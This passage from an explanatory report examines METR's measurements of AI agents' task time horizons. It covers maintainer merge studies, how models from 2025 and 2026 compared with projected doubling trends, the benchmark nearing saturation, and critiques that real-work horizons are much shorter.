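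METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, one per issue, and found none that a maintainer could have merged (accepted into the project) without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

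Four passing submissions are too few to establish how often working code is unusable. Even if maintainers would accept half of such code, all four would be rejected about one time in 16. METR's staff, rather than the maintainers, judged the submissions. Both projects had strict standards, and the agent used a basic scaffold and had no chance to respond to criticism.

METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addressed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without being told who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR measured the models against that rate. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that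 passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to merge.

Half is much better than none, but the newer study was easier in two ways. The human versions of the changes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the August study. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault in all four working submissions from August.

Whether the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer is growing matters most for the projections. The share of issues that the models solved to a maintainer's satisfaction rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5) than the share they solved well enough to pass the tests. METR called this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

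## How later models compared with the projections

By November 2026 METR had measured models with time horizons tens of times longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the results were much closer to the faster of the two 2025 trends. This comparison starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes on 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released it, and projects forward to each later model's release date using the long-run doubling time of 212 days and the recent one of 104 days.

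Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 273 days later, so the two projections for it are:

59 × 2^(273/212) ≈ 144 minutes, or 2.4 hours

59 × 2^(273/104) ≈ 364 minutes, or 6.1 hours

METR's first estimate for the model was 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Model | Release date | Task suite | Measured 50% horizon (95% interval, where available) | Projected at 212 days | Projected at 104 days |
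|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 23 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 18 min | 1 h 45 min |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 50 min | 1 h 32 min | 2 h 25 min |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 41 min | 2 h 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 1.0 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 2.4 h | 6.1 h |
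| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 1.1 | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | 3.0 h | 9.9 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 7 April 2026 | 1.1 | probably above 16 h | 3.7 h | 14.8 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | 2 | about 40 h | 6.0 h | 39.5 h |

The last two rows are rougher than the others. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which suggests the model's estimate was in that range. The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from a press report that the model can finish tasks of "about a work week", counted here as 40 hours. The projections in that row are for 1 September 2026.

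METR also doesn't measure every leading model. Its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, so the table may leave out some of the highest estimates.

### The models of 2025

OpenAI released o3 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its horizon was above both projections. The conference version of METR's paper led with o3's horizon of 110 minutes instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. One forum commenter calculated that if horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, the best models would reach 16 hours in about a year and METR's tasks would be too short to measure them. METR posted its 16-hour warning almost 13 months later.

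METR gave o3 a larger token budget than earlier models, which let it read and write more text on each attempt. This was raised as an objection to the o3 result, but it makes the comparison unfair only if the earlier models were running out of tokens. METR says it checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough. Some of o3's lead may still have come from using more tokens per attempt, but this matters little for the later rows, where the gains are many times larger.

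Progress looked slower over the summer. Claude Opus 4 was barely above the long-run projection. In August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, noted that GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes beat the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes, set by xAI's Grok 4. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then, because companies were spending so much more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outcomes). He put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The table gives the same 135 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.

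The accelerating curve behind *AI 2027* did worse. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the curve projected four hours by the end of 2025. No model came close to that, since Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model METR had measured that year, had a 50% horizon of under five hours, and 80% horizons are several times shorter.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the average doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to 119 days. All the 2025 models in the table except o3 were between the two projections, and the last of them was nearer the fast one. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 includes both projected values, 2.4 and 6.1 hours, so that measurement does not show which trend was right.

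### The speed-up in early 2026

Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged suite of January 2026, gave a faster growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the update, put it at about ten times a year, or a doubling about every 110 days, compared with 3.3 times a year for the original long-run trend. The post described this as confirming the faster trend that METR had been unsure about in 2025. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of companies' spending on computing and could no longer grow so quickly.

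Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, and METR estimated that its horizon was higher still, at about 12 hours. This was above the fast projection of 9.9 hours, and even the low end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the slow projection of 3.0 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 5.8 hours, between the two projections.

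Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Her median for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her guess slightly in case growth had sped up. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her 24-hour median was far too low. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she found it implausible that, after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

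Cotra's reasons included Claude Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She also pointed to AI agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. However, those projects had unusually precise specifications, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary software work.

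GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of 40 hours was well above the median of Cotra's January forecast and about equal to her 80th percentile. It was well below 100 hours, though companies released stronger models in November. The fast projection from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes gives 88 hours for the end of 2026, and the slow one gives nine hours.

Errors in the human task times probably don't explain the speed-up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertain human times, failed human attempts and tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not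 test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the growth rate.

Progress also sped up on other benchmarks, mostly in the same kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models for comparison. Programs can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

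### The 16-hour ceiling

To measure a model's 50% time horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the model usually passes and many that it usually fails. It had both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was running out of tasks that were hard enough for the models of 2026. It had only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took a person over 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

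The confidence intervals were wider for later models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top of the interval was a little over three times the bottom. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 11 times the bottom, and for Claude Opus 4.6 more than 12. There were few long tasks, so the fitted curve depended heavily on a handful of results, and METR had estimated rather than measured most of the human times for those tasks. METR did not believe the upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 and said it would be surprised if the model's true horizon were over 20 hours.

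Adding longer tasks is expensive. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post about METR's benchmark, noted that timing humans on the existing tasks had taken several researcher-years and was still incomplete. The commenter expected the cost of building and timing tasks to rise exponentially with their length, and expected longer tasks to be less valid as a test because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained.

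Cotra questioned whether the measure still makes sense at that length. A team can often split a month-long software project into parts and finish sooner, but several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. METR already excludes the extreme case, since it would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. If most year-long projects are collections of week-long tasks, an AI that reliably handles 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any size.

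Cotra thought dividing up a long project would probably not work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. Going from 40 hours to 80 may mean something different from going from 30 minutes to an hour, even though both are one doubling on METR's chart.

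### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's results on Time Horizon 2, a suite of harder tasks. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. The frontier horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

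The time horizon doubled about every 110 days, close to the 104-day doubling time METR had fitted to the models of 2024. If growth continued at this rate from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach one month (167 hours) around April 2027. METR's central estimate in March 2025 was late 2029. METR had trusted the 2024 fit less than the long-run trend, but the 2024 fit matched growth over the following 18 months much more closely.

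METR also tested models' judgment on tasks related to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

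Models were also improving at designing tests. METR rated newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But such ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

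### Horizons on companies' own work

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks its employees assigned than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data and Google's published figures for its Gemini 4 Argon model to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

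Naam compared 80% horizons. For the benchmark side, he used estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR-style horizon, rather than METR's own measurements. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

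These ratios imply that the 80% horizon was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. METR's original 80% estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far weaker model, was 15 minutes. The comparison shows that the horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer. Comparing the companies' results with the best model from any company, instead of with the same models, makes the larger ratios about four times higher. The index conversion is another source of error, because few models with horizons beyond 16 hours have reliable METR measurements to check it against.

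Naam also responds to critics who raise the problem of impossible tasks. METR designs its tasks so that a skilled person can finish them, but employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the feasible ones to reach 80% overall. Its odds of success on feasible requests would have to be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On a curve with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope of about 1, this would cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon.

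The human times may also differ. If the companies measure task length by how long employees who know the project take, the difference METR found between contractors and maintainers could explain much of a 33-fold gap, even if the models are equally capable.

METR expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude", and a 33-fold or 41-fold difference falls within that range. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the gap and is working on it. His criticism applies more to forecasts that extend METR's trend to research as a whole.

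If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter than METR's but doubled just as fast, they would lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Naam argues that real-work horizons are also growing more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much less between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. But four months at one company is weak evidence about a growth rate, because even at the current pace the horizon would double little more than once in that time, and the kind of work employees gave the models may have changed as the models improved.

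Independent tests support Naam's claim about the level, though not the trend. In November, Hong tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Earlier in November, METR had examined internal evidence at Anthropic and found that AI might be making the company's AI progress about twice as fast, which would be hard to reconcile with models that were useful only for ten-minute jobs. Outsiders can't check how strong that evidence is because the published study is heavily redacted, for which Naam blames Anthropic.
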